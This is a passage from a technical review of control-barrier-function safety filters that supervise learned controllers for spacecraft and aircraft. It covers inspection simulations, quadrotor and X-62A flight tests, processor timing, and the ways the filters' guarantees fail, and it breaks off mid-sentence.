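In 2021, Dunlap and colleagues compared four filter designs on a docking task, but without a learned policy. Dunlap, Mote and others then added a learned policy in a study first presented in 2022. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the policy received the spacecraft's position and velocity in the orbital plane and proposed a force. The safety limit was a maximum speed that decreased as the spacecraft neared the target. The study compared policies trained with no filter, with only a penalty for speeding, and with each of four filter designs.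 Its tests included starting points outside the training range, but all training and testing took place in a simulation with linear dynamics.

In Hamilton and colleagues' ablation study, a penalty alone removed more than 99% of violations in two-dimensional docking but left about one per flight.

### Inspection with every limit enforced at once

The 2024 six-degree-of-freedom inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues is a much harder test. The policy controls three thrusts and three torques, while a projection filter enforces limits on position, speed, pointing, rotation, temperature and battery charge together. Some of these limits can conflict. For example, the solar panels face the same way as the sensor, so the battery limit turns that side towards the Sun, while the pointing limit keeps it at least 40 degrees away from it.

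The task is to view 100 points spread over a sphere with a radius of 10 metres. A point counts as viewed when it is in the sensor's field of view and in sunlight, and some points carry more weight than others. The flight succeeds when the viewed points make up 95% of the total weight. Part of the sphere is always dark, so the spacecraft has to follow the sunlight around the sphere, which takes about half an orbit.

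Dunlap and colleagues used PPO to train ten policies with the filter and ten without it. The reward increased for new points and decreased for fuel use, torque, crashes, drifting too far away and running out of power. The policy chose a command every 10 seconds, but the filter ran every second because its proof assumes continuous operation. Between the policy's updates, the filter took its own previous output as the proposed command, so a correction needed for one second could last up to ten seconds.

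With so many limits, the quadratic program sometimes has no solution. The study therefore gave every limit except collision avoidance a slack variable, which lets the program violate that limit's barrier condition by $\delta$, with a penalty of $10^{12}\delta^2$. The penalty is so large that the program practically never relaxes a limit unless the limits conflict.

The filter first ran behind a conventional controller that Dunlap and colleagues had designed to push the spacecraft against its limits, and it kept the spacecraft within all of them for 2,000 seconds. They then flew each trained policy from the same 100 starting states:

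| Measure | Trained and flown without filter | Trained and flown with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of points viewed | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Flight time | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Fuel, as total change in velocity | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time with any limit broken | 4.736% | 0.215% |
| Speed limit that falls with distance | 4.242% | 0.001% |
| No collision if thrust fails | 0.989% | 0% |
| Sensor too close to the Sun | 0.496% | 0% |
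| Collision avoidance | 0.144% | 0% |
| Speed along one axis, three limits added | 0% | 0.207% |
| Temperature | 0% | 0.007% |

The filter cut the time the spacecraft spent in violation by a factor of 22 and eliminated the most dangerous kinds of violation. But with the filter, the spacecraft used 46% more fuel and took about 8% longer.

The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit. Without the filter, nine tenths of the time in violation involved the distance-dependent speed limit. The reward did not penalize breaking it, so training gave those policies no incentive to obey a limit that slowed them down. A penalty-only group, like the one in the docking study, would have made a fairer comparison. The temperature and battery limits also provide little evidence either way, because the unfiltered policies never broke them.

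Almost all the violations that remained with the filter were speeds above 5 metres per second along one axis. The distance-dependent limit forbids such speeds within about 620 metres of the target, and the filtered policies almost never broke that limit. The spacecraft must therefore have been more than 620 metres away, although every flight started within 100 metres. This suggests that in a few flights the spacecraft strayed far from its task and the filter mainly kept it within the 800-metre boundary. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the violations to conflicts between limits and consider the violated limits low priority.

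The filter also improved performance early in training. Without it, the first policies soon crashed, drifted away or ran out of power, whereas the filter kept the spacecraft flying long enough to view almost all the points from the start. By the end of training, both groups completed the task. The study tested each policy only in the setup it had trained in, so it does not measure how much the policies trained with the filter depended on it.

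### Quadrotors in place of spacecraft

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used quadrotors in a caged laboratory because tests in orbit are expensive and risky. A computer simulated the spacecraft's motion in orbit, and a quadrotor flew a scaled-down copy of the path. In the main runs, 1 metre in the laboratory represented 65 metres in orbit, and 1 second represented 10 seconds.

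The task was a simpler version of the inspection, with a spacecraft that always faced its target. The policies trained without a filter or any penalty for breaking limits. A projection filter added after training enforced limits on distance and speed.

In the team's first six runs, the policy and the filter used only simulated states, so the quadrotor just displayed the result. Without the filter, one policy circled the target and viewed almost all the points within 350 seconds. With the filter on, the same policy flew a slightly tighter circle because the filter often intervened to limit its speed. It missed some of the points but used 10 metres per second less fuel. In the six-degree-of-freedom study, by contrast, the filtered policies used more fuel.

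The team then repeated three of the runs with real measurements. Cameras tracked the quadrotor. The computer converted its position and speed to the orbital scale and passed them to the policy, the filter or both.

- In the run with only the policy, the thrust commands chattered as the policy reacted to noise, and the path drifted towards a wall of the laboratory.
- The run with both the policy and the spacecraft filter went much the same way. In both runs, a separate filter that protects the laboratory had to intervene to keep the quadrotor off the wall.
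- In the run with only the filter, a conventional controller steered the spacecraft straight at the target. The filter should have stopped it 10 metres away, the distance at which the study counts a collision, but both the simulated and the measured positions crossed that boundary. The spacecraft then stayed close to the boundary instead of continuing to the target, because the barrier condition pushes a vehicle back once $h$ is negative.

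The crossed boundary counts against the spacecraft filter, but the drift towards the wall does not, because the filter had no information about the wall. The basic proof assumes that the filter receives the vehicle's true state, but here it received a noisy measurement with no margin for error.

Scaling the laboratory measurements up to orbital distances made the noise worse than it might be in orbit. A position error of 1.5 centimetres became about 1 metre, and a speed error of 1 centimetre per second became 6.5 centimetres per second. That speed error was about a fifth of the 30-centimetre-per-second limit at the starting distance of 48 metres. A spacecraft with accurate sensors might therefore do better.

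Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to disturbances and that minor improvements would assure safety in all scenarios. The filter-only run supports much less, because the spacecraft hit its target by the study's own collision limit, and the filter only stopped the conventional controller from driving it on to the target's centre. The team did not fly an improved filter, such as the robust barrier functions they recommend, and their two best-performing policies flew only from simulated states.

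The laboratory's own filter performed better in these runs, probably in part because it used a model of the quadrotor itself. It protected the hardware whatever the spacecraft software did, much like the inner filter in a nested design.

### Can a spacecraft's computer keep up?

Spacecraft processors are often years behind those on the ground because designers must protect them against radiation. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long the simpler inspection policy and its filter take to run on such hardware. They report that the two together produce a safe command in under 20 milliseconds if the filter uses an explicit safe set and the continuous-time barrier condition.

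The tests used three commercial boards from NVIDIA's Jetson series and one radiation-tolerant computer, the Unibap iX10. Commercial boards suit short missions in low orbit, while radiation-tolerant computers suit longer missions in low orbit or short missions in geostationary orbit. The study did not test a radiation-hardened processor, the type suited to long missions.

The table gives times in milliseconds for the policy and filter together. "Typical" is the average of the middle half of the runs. The implicit filter simulated a 20-second backup manoeuvre in 1-second steps.

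| Processor | Filter | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | Explicit | 2.4–4.6 | 15.0 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Implicit | 13.3–13.4 | 31.6 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Discrete-time | 9.1–12.9 | 886 |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | Explicit | 4.4–4.5 | 6.9 |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | Implicit | 19.4–20.2 | 45.2 |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | Discrete-time | 14.6–15.3 | 1,925 |
| Unibap iX10 | Explicit | 0.14–0.15 | 2.0 |
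| Unibap iX10 | Implicit | 5.2–5.6 | 9.8 |
| Unibap iX10 | Discrete-time | 3.7–12.8 | 60,000 |

The discrete-time filter's typical run times are acceptable, but its longest run reached the solver's one-minute time limit. This filter needs a general non-linear solver, which may search for a long time without finding an answer. The explicit filter solves a quadratic program, which has a far more predictable run time.

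The iX10 outperformed the commercial boards partly because its programs were written in C++, while the boards ran Python.

A policy that proposes safe commands can also make the filter faster. On the AGX Orin, the explicit filter typically took 2.8 milliseconds to correct random commands from safe states. The policy and filter together took 2.4 milliseconds, because the solver finishes sooner when a command needs little or no correction.

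Dunlap and colleagues estimate that inspection requires at most 10 updates a second, or 100 milliseconds per update, and conclude that every configuration except the discrete-time one is fast enough. Their measurements include two exceptions. With random commands and states that might lie outside the safe set, one run of the explicit filter took 148 milliseconds on the Jetson Orin Nano. One run of an implicit filter with 10-second steps took 543 milliseconds on the AGX Xavier. Python or the operating system may have caused these delays, and they would do little harm in a task where the filter runs once a second, as in the six-degree-of-freedom study. But a designer who needs a guarantee has to plan for the longest possible delay, which a thousand test runs cannot establish.

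The timing results are for a filter with only six limits on position and speed. The study did not time the larger filter that also controls rotation, temperature and battery charge.

### Turning a telescope past the Sun

In their May 2026 study, Yang and Ben-Larbi tested what a filter adds to a policy that has already learned to stay within the limit. Each turn covered between 80 and 180 degrees, and the telescope again had to stay out of the forbidden cone. The policy first learned to turn the spacecraft with no cone present. In the second phase of training, each simulated flight had a cone on the shortest path to the target, and the reward included a penalty that rose steeply as the telescope approached it.

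The policy trained without the filter. Yang and Ben-Larbi then flew it in 10,000 simulations without a filter and repeated the test with two settings of the filter's parameter $\mu$, which acts as the assumed deceleration:

| Measure | No filter | Filter, $\mu = 0.0025$ | Filter, $\mu = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that did not settle on the target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
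| Mean time to settle | 27.81 s | 28.47 s | 37.21 s |
| Mean control effort (N²m²s) | 76.0 | 73.3 | 68.7 |

The policy trained with standard learning entered the cone and exposed the telescope in 266 of 10,000 runs. The filter prevented all of these violations. It added two thirds of a second, and the spacecraft used slightly less control effort. This comparison is fairer than the inspection study's because training gave the unfiltered policy a strong incentive to stay within the limit.

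The last column shows the effect of making $\mu$ 25 times smaller. The permitted speed towards the cone is proportional to $\sqrt{\mu}$, so the telescope can approach only a fifth as fast. At 10 degrees outside a 30-degree cone, the maximum falls from about 2 degrees per second to 0.4. With this smaller value, the spacecraft took a third longer to settle than without a filter, and more than twice as many runs failed to settle.

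Even with the better setting, some simulated spacecraft stopped slightly off target or kept swinging around the wrong direction. Yang and Ben-Larbi traced these failures to the policy. A safety filter cannot correct such errors because it has no information about where the telescope should end up pointing.

Finding no violations in 10,000 runs puts the violation rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb for tests without failures, but only under the simulated conditions. The spacecraft had the same inertia as in training, there was only one cone, and no disturbances acted on the spacecraft, so Yang and Ben-Larbi set the filter's allowances for disturbances to small values. The result mainly confirms that the filter works when its model is correct, as the proof predicts. The measured performance penalty is more informative, and it was very small for a policy that seldom needed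 correction.

### How far the evidence reaches

The November 2026 review by Lu and colleagues covers 203 papers from the wider field and concludes that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation.

Lu and colleagues describe twelve papers in more detail, two from each of six areas. Only four of them used any hardware:

- one controller ran on a platform with real reaction wheels;
- another ran on a small flight-type processor connected to a simulated satellite;
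- a landing policy received pictures from a real camera on an optical bench;
- eight vehicles floating on air bearings followed formation paths that the learned policy had computed beforehand.

Three of the twelve examples included a safety layer that could override the policy, and all three ran only in simulation. The twelve are not a random sample, so these proportions don't carry over to the other papers. Elsewhere in the review, a learned planner for satellites that rearrange their own modules ran on an electromagnetic test rig. Its safety layer removed forbidden moves before the planner chose one, which is easier than correcting a continuous thrust command.

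The review also warns that any safety claim depends on the assumptions behind it, such as an accurate model and state estimate. The inspection and reorientation simulations satisfied most of these assumptions by design, since the simulated vehicle obeyed the same equations as the filter's model and the filter knew its exact state. In the quadrotor run with measured states, the filter no longer had the exact state, and the quadrotor crossed the filter's boundary. One run is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it is the only result among these studies that tests the assumption of an accurate state estimate.

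Lu and colleagues add that the complete system, not the learned policy, should get credit for meeting a limit. In the reorientation study, for instance, the policy had zero violations with a filter but entered the forbidden cone about once in 38 runs without it.

None of the docking, inspection, quadrotor, processor or reorientation studies took place in orbit. The quadrotor demonstration came closest to spaceflight, but it used cameras outside the vehicle, whereas a spacecraft has to estimate its distance from a target with its own sensors.

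## What have flight tests and aircraft studies shown?

Learned policies and a filter based on barrier functions have both flown on the same full-size fighter jet, but only separately in the published tests. An older switching system protected the jet when the learned policies were flying it, and the barrier-based filter corrected a human pilot's commands.

### Learned agents behind the X-62A's safety trips

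The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A 2022 upgrade gave it enough computing power to run machine learning models but left its protection against faulty software unchanged. According to The Air Current, this protection system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

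This is a switching filter whose backup manoeuvre ends with a person at the controls. Recovery takes time, and Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after the filter trips, "things still look like they're going bad initially". He also said that every test with the learned agents counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

The first agents flew in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights in 16 days, with agents from two programmes. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated opponent at long range. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, flew dogfights against simulated aircraft. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. An official credited the safety trips with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness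 questions. The safety trips offer this benefit because the evidence for them does not depend on the policy.

In September 2023, ACE moved on to dogfights with a real, crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 flights came before the dogfights, so the total may be higher. The engagements began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds.

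Reinforcement learning produced at least some of these agents. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes agents that flew millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before live flights began.

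In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They also suggested a correction, which was to limit its closing speed according to its distance from the target. This resembles the distance-dependent speed limit for spacecraft, but the engineers built it into the agent's training, which influences its behavior but doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit.

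Shield AI also lists conditions for calling off an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. These conditions describe a constraint set rather than a safe set. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour have less than 0.6 seconds to avoid each other, while two flying side by side at the same distance are in no immediate danger.

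### What the officials' safety record covers

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent during the dogfights. ACE's programme manager said the same of the earlier flights. According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials did not say who won, citing national security.

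These statements are encouraging, but they concern the pilots' decisions, and none gives the number of automatic safety trips. A pilot might never have touched the switch whether the agent set off a trip on every flight or never came near a limit. Even 21 flights without a failure would only put the failure rate below about one flight in seven, by the usual rule of thumb. The software also changed heavily between flights, so no single agent has a record that long.

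Throughout 2025, according to Aerospace America, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to develop agents that evade missiles. The agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations and then flew the real aircraft. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports over 100 test points, again with pilots on board who could disengage the agent. The project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could warn that an agent is in unfamiliar conditions, but it does not compute a safe command.

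In the HAVE HEAT tests, which ended in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The agent both locked onto the target and flew the aircraft, whereas people had done the locking in the earlier dogfight tests. The sensor matters for any future separation filter because separation limits depend on distance, which a passive infrared sensor measures much less well than direction.

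All these flights relied on a safety pilot as the final safeguard. The Air Force intends to use similar agents on uncrewed aircraft, where an automatic system would have to complete the recovery by itself.

### A blended filter against a determined pilot

A safety trip also interrupts the manoeuvre that caused it. A filter that intervenes gradually can let the aircraft fly along a limit, and Singletary and colleagues list avoiding safety trips as one aim of their load-factor test. They flew their blended filter on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. The filter mixes the pilot's commands with commands for a 180-degree turn. They published the results in March 2026 and believe the filter was the first barrier-based controller flown on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

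The filter completed all 14 test points in five flights, while the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | Limits held; the aircraft oscillated near the floor |
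| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The filter banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | Fence and floor held; load factor overshot slightly |

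The load-factor overshoots occurred because the filter's simple lag model did not match the real aircraft. They provide little evidence about blending, because the filter enforced the load-factor limits by clamping the command.

The combined tests were more demanding because the limits interact. In one of them, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the fence. To hold altitude in a steady turn with bank angle $\phi$, an aircraft needs a load factor of

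$$N_z = \frac{1}{\cos\phi},$$

which comes to 3.86 g at 75 degrees. At about 75.5 degrees it reaches the 4 g limit, so any steeper turn would have cost either altitude or a broken load-factor limit. The pilot then turned away, got control back, and came at the fence a second time while descending to the floor. The filter turned the aircraft away from the fence again and allowed the pilot to pull up, but only to 4 g.

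In the altitude test, the backup controller's share of the command, $\lambda$, never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot began to descend from the ceiling, $\lambda$ quickly fell to zero, because the filter restricts only movement towards a limit. In the geofence test, $\lambda$ stayed close to 1 while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, so the pilot had almost no influence.

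#### Why the aircraft bounced

Near the floor, the aircraft moved gently up and down for about 50 seconds as the pilot kept pushing it down. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to fluctuations in $\lambda$. As the aircraft sinks, the backup controller's command is weighted more heavily and pushes the aircraft up. The margin then grows, and the pilot regains authority and pushes the aircraft down again.

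The braking vehicle shows how this can happen without delay or noise. Suppose the policy always proposes 1, the backup controller always commands −1, and $\beta = 1$. The two commands cancel when $\lambda = 1/2$, which happens when the vehicle is at rest about 35 centimetres from the obstacle. A vehicle that starts from rest at two metres swings around that point. It stops 1 centimetre from the obstacle, rolls back to 78 centimetres, returns to 12, rolls back to 62, and continues with slightly smaller swings. At low speed, the margin depends almost entirely on position, so the filter acts like a spring with very little damping. The aircraft's backup controller adds some damping, so the comparison is only qualitative.

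A stronger blending function would reduce the oscillation by giving the backup controller more weight close to the limit. Singletary and colleagues decided against this because they wanted the pilot to keep enough authority near the limit. They also found that the filter already became active relatively far from the floor, and a stronger function would restrict the pilot further. A better backup manoeuvre might help with both problems.

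With a learned policy, the designer could choose the stronger blending function, because a network has no need to feel in control.

If the test points count as independent trials, fourteen successes imply with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in five. The flights are better evidence that the method works on a real fighter, with its delays and unmodelled dynamics, than that it is reliable.

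### Has a learned policy flown behind such a filter?

A limited search of published accounts found no full-scale flight in which an optimising or blended filter supervised a learned policy. The article on the blended filter describes it as suitable for AI controllers too, but a human pilot flew all 14 test points.

The closest candidate is HAVE HOLIDAYS, a second series of X-62A tests in April 2026. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, lists an autonomous agent from an outside company and "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. A U.S. Air Force photo caption dates one completed test mission to 29 April. Air & Space Forces Magazine implies that the agent flew to test the rules, but Kohler lists them as separate items. Neither article explains how the rules work or whether the agent was learned. The rules might blend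 commands, switch controllers or reject certain waypoints.

In a much smaller demonstration with a quadrotor, Dunlap and colleagues combined a learned policy with a projection filter. However, the policy and filter controlled a simulated spacecraft, and the quadrotor copied the spacecraft's path.

The flights with a human pilot did not test some ways in which a learned policy's commands can differ from a pilot's. In theory, the filter's guarantee covers every proposed command, and a pilot who deliberately pushes against the limits tests that guarantee more severely than a policy that has learned to respect them. But a pilot moves the stick fairly smoothly, while a network can reverse its command at every control step. The theorem behind the blended filter also assumes that the proposed command varies continuously with the aircraft's state. Most neural networks with continuous outputs satisfy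 this assumption, but an agent that picks from a list of manoeuvres does not.

### Collision avoidance with a learned controller, in simulation

Molnar and colleagues placed a barrier-based filter after a learned controller in a detailed simulation model of the X-62A. Engineers had built the model from flight test data by joining linear models for different flight conditions, and it included time delays. The controller, a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, held the aircraft at a given altitude, heading and speed by commanding throttle, roll rate and load factor. It comes from a line of work that includes *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022). That paper analyzes the hazards of a learned autopilot for formation flight, whose commands pass through a filter meant to prevent collisions and geofence violations.

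The filter used a much simpler model, in which acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate can be commanded directly. It converted the network's commands into these quantities, corrected them, and converted them back. When another aircraft conflicted with the planned path, the filter steered the simulated X-62A clear of that aircraft. The simulation was set to end if the X-62A exceeded limits on quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip or control surface deflection, much as the real aircraft's safety trips would end a test. The filter did not guarantee that the aircraft would stay within these limits, so Molnar and colleagues again relied on tuning. They describe this single scenario as a first step.

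The barrier function behind the manoeuvre solves the problem of the aircraft that tried to stop in mid-air in front of a fence. It starts from a higher-order function $h_e$ of position and velocity and subtracts a term for the turning rate:

$$h_b = h_e - \frac{1}{2\mu}(R_s - R)^2,$$

where $R$ is the aircraft's turning rate and $R_s$ is the rate that would keep it safe. The margin counts as smaller whenever the aircraft is not turning as it should. Since banking changes $R$, the roll command now appears in the derivative of $h_b$, and the filter can use it. With the study's value $\mu = 0.0001$, a difference of 0.1 radians per second takes 50 metres off the margin. And because $h_b$ is never larger than $h_e$, keeping it non-negative also enforces the original condition. Control theorists call this step-by-step construction backstepping.

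On the simple model, with a conventional flight controller, this filter handled another aircraft and a two-sided geofence at the same time. It made the aircraft speed up, climb and turn left to avoid the other aircraft, then turn right to avoid the fence. After that, it never stopped intervening, because the planned route lay beyond the fence and the flight controller kept steering towards it.

A second design needs no model of the aircraft's dynamics. The filter corrects the commanded *velocity*, and an existing flight controller makes the aircraft follow it. For a single boundary at distance $d$ beyond the required buffer, the permitted speed towards it is

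$$\gamma d - \sigma,$$

where $\gamma$ limits how fast the margin may shrink and $\sigma$ allows for imperfect tracking. With the study's values of 0.1 per second and 3 metres per second, an aircraft 1 kilometre away may approach at 97 metres per second.

The proof requires the flight controller to reduce its tracking error faster than the filter lets the margin shrink. In the simulation, these rates were 0.2 and 0.1 per second. The proof also requires extra distance at the start if the aircraft isn't yet following the commanded velocity, at least 83 metres for an initial error of 10 metres per second. The filter avoided the same aircraft and fence as the first design, but needed larger control inputs. Designers therefore have to choose between deriving a complicated barrier function and relying on a flight controller that tracks well.

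### A filter above a small aircraft's autopilot

Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, also leave the autopilot in place and change only its commands. Their filter uses hand-written rules to check a short list of possible corrections. The adaptive fixed-wing controller with hedging kept a conventional controller in the loop too, but its projection filter enforced limits on attitude and rotation.

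The learned supervisor can do nothing or make one of six corrections: raise or lower the commanded airspeed by 2 metres per second, the altitude by 10 metres or the heading by 3 degrees. It scores each option with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of an action in a given state, and with a second estimate based on a rough prediction of the correction's effect. The filter removes options that look risky, such as a climb when the aircraft is flying well below its commanded airspeed in strong wind. It never removes the option to do nothing, so the supervisor always has at least one option.

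This filter is weaker than a control barrier function because the second estimate, which rates performance, can overrule most of the safety tests. A correction that fails the risk tests can still pass if that estimate rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, unless one particular rule forbids it. In severe disturbances, when the path error is large or certain other conditions hold, the supervisor bypasses the filter and uses plain Q-learning, because its designers trust the prediction least in those conditions. Iscan and Temiz state that the design is not a safety certificate.

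They compared it with the autopilot alone and with an unfiltered Q-learning supervisor in 20 simulated flights of 45 to 60 seconds each, many of them with strong wind and turbulence:

| Measure | Autopilot alone | Q-learning, no filter | Q-learning with second estimate and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error | 338.6 m | 88.8 m | 44.8 m |
| Median path error | 170.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Mean airspeed error | 10.5 m/s | 15.1 m/s | 15.2 m/s |
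| Time with excessive load or saturated actuators | 0.48% | 0.31% | 0.33% |

The filtered version halved the mean path error of plain Q-learning, but nearly all of the difference came from two flights, in which the error fell from 493 to 57 metres and from 620 to 215 metres. Because the filtered version also has the second estimate, we can't tell from this comparison whether the filter or the second estimate reduced the error in these flights.

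The filter did not improve on plain Q-learning in these flights on the measure closest to safety. In a separate set of 3,000 eight-second runs, the share of time in violation was slightly lower with the filter, at 0.038% compared with 0.045%. The autopilot alone followed the path best in those runs.

The comparison with the autopilot also needs some caution. Both learned versions had an additional component that managed the aircraft's energy, and both continued to learn during the test flights. The simulated aircraft weighs 1.56 kilograms and has a wingspan of 1.4 metres, but its nominal airspeed was 140 metres per second (about 500 kilometres per hour). Iscan and Temiz describe this speed as a stress-test value, not a limit of the aircraft.

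## When does the guarantee fail?

The proof for a projection filter covers a vehicle that starts in the safe set, moves as the model predicts, and carries out every command immediately and in full. The filter must also know the vehicle's true state and have a permitted command available at every state. Any of these conditions can fail in flight, and the proof then no longer applies, even though the filter still sends commands. (Nor does the proof cover hazards that nobody encoded, and it needs extra margins if the computer holds each command between samples.)

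### No permitted command

Suppose the braking vehicle is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at 1.5 metres per second, so $h = -0.25$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the barrier condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{h}{2v} - 1 = -\frac{0.25}{3} - 1 \approx -1.08.$$

The actuators can deliver only −1, so the quadratic program has no solution. In the ideal model, a filter that runs from a safe start never lets the vehicle reach this state, but a gust could put it there. At the same position and 1.3 metres per second, the vehicle is still safe, with $h = 0.31$. A gust from behind that adds 0.2 metres per second takes it out of the safe set. The vehicle can also start outside the safe set if another controller hands it over at too high a speed. Checking that $h \ge 0$ before the policy takes over prevents an unsafe start but doesn't protect against later gusts.

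In this example, the missing solution correctly indicates that a collision is unavoidable. In other cases, a filter can have no solution while the vehicle is in no danger. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, call infeasibility "intrinsic" if the chosen set is not control invariant, and "representational" if the set is sound but the designer chose an unsuitable $h$ or $\alpha$. One of their examples, with its constant set to 1, is the system

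$$\dot x = x(1 - x^2) + xu, \qquad -\tfrac14 \le u \le \tfrac14,$$

which must keep $x$ between −1 and 1. Take $h = 1 - x^2$. With $\alpha(h) = h/2$, a permitted command always exists. With $\alpha(h) = h/4$, none exists when $x$ is between about 0.42 and 0.83 in either direction. Yet at the edge itself, the actuator can push the state back inside. The system drifts outwards fastest partway to the edge, and the smaller $\alpha$ forbids the margin from shrinking that quickly. Doubling $\alpha$ repairs the filter without changing the set.

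No choice of $h$ or $\alpha$ can remove intrinsic infeasibility, so the designer has to shrink the set or install stronger actuators. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing the set first and adjusting the barrier function only if the set passes.

Limits that are easy to meet separately can be infeasible together, as when the braking vehicle has an obstacle in front and a pursuer behind. Mousavi and colleagues warn that testing several quadratic barrier functions separately does not show that one command can satisfy them all. They also show that a larger gain doesn't always help, even with a single limit. If a linear system with unlimited inputs must stay outside an ellipsoid, either every positive gain $k$ in $\alpha(h) = kh$ works throughout the safe set or none does.

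### What slack and fallback manoeuvres preserve

A common remedy is to let the filter break the barrier condition at a price. The filter chooses a slack variable $\delta$ along with the command and solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u - u_{RL}\|^2 + M\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h + L_g h\,u + \alpha(h) + \delta \ge 0, \quad u_{min} \le u \le u_{max}.$$

A solution now always exists. When the vehicle is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the policy proposes full acceleration, any $M$ above about 2.7 yields full braking, the best available command.

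A finite penalty also loosens the condition even when a permitted command exists. At $p = -1$, $v = 1$, the filter should send −0.5, but it sends −0.2 with $M = 1$ and −0.496 with $M = 100$. This is why the six-degree-of-freedom inspection study used a weight of $10^{12}$.

*V-OCBF* (2025) learns barrier functions from recorded data and uses the same formulation. Its slack stayed close to zero in experiments because the learning process already accounts for the actuator limits, but the experiments don't prove that it always will. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that slack ensures that a solution exists, but not that the resulting command is safe.

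The slack $\delta$ must not relax the actuator limits, because the filter would then rely on force the vehicle can't produce. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) keeps slack out of these limits and proves that no amount of it can enlarge the set of deliverable commands. Designers should also record $\delta$ in flight, since the safety proof does not apply whenever it is above zero.

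The alternative is a fallback manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller ready for states where the quadratic program has no solution. The guarantee still holds if the vehicle is in a state from which that controller can keep it safe. Otherwise, the manoeuvre can only reduce the damage.

Hobbs and colleagues add that steering back towards the safe set is not always the best response to an inevitable collision, and they point to a method that minimises damage instead. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter to approximate the command with the lowest predicted peak harm when no command is safe. They tested it on the braking vehicle between two walls, where no controller could keep the vehicle within the limit from 350 of the sampled starting states. From those states, the vehicle went an average of 0.15 metres past the limit, the same as under the best possible controller.

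### A wrong model of the vehicle

Suppose the actuators deliver only 80% of every command, perhaps because of low supply pressure, and the filter's model still assumes 100%. The vehicle then needs $v^2/1.6$ metres to stop instead of $v^2/2$, and the true safe set is

$$-1.6p - v^2 \ge 0.$$

At 1 metre from the obstacle, the highest safe speed falls from 1.41 to 1.26 metres per second. The filter accepts speeds between those two values as safe, although a collision is already certain.

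A cautious $\alpha$ can hide this error at short range. With $\alpha(h) = h$ and a policy that always proposes full acceleration, a simulated vehicle that starts at rest 1.75 metres from the obstacle doesn't hit it, because the filter intervenes early enough to compensate for the weak brakes. From 10 metres away, the same vehicle reaches higher speeds and hits the obstacle at about half a metre per second. It leaves the true safe set about 2.4 metres before the obstacle, but the filter's $h$ stays positive until about 0.8 metres before it. A successful test at low speed is therefore weak evidence that the filter will work at high speed.

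A *robust* barrier function includes the error in the condition. Hobbs and colleagues write the model as

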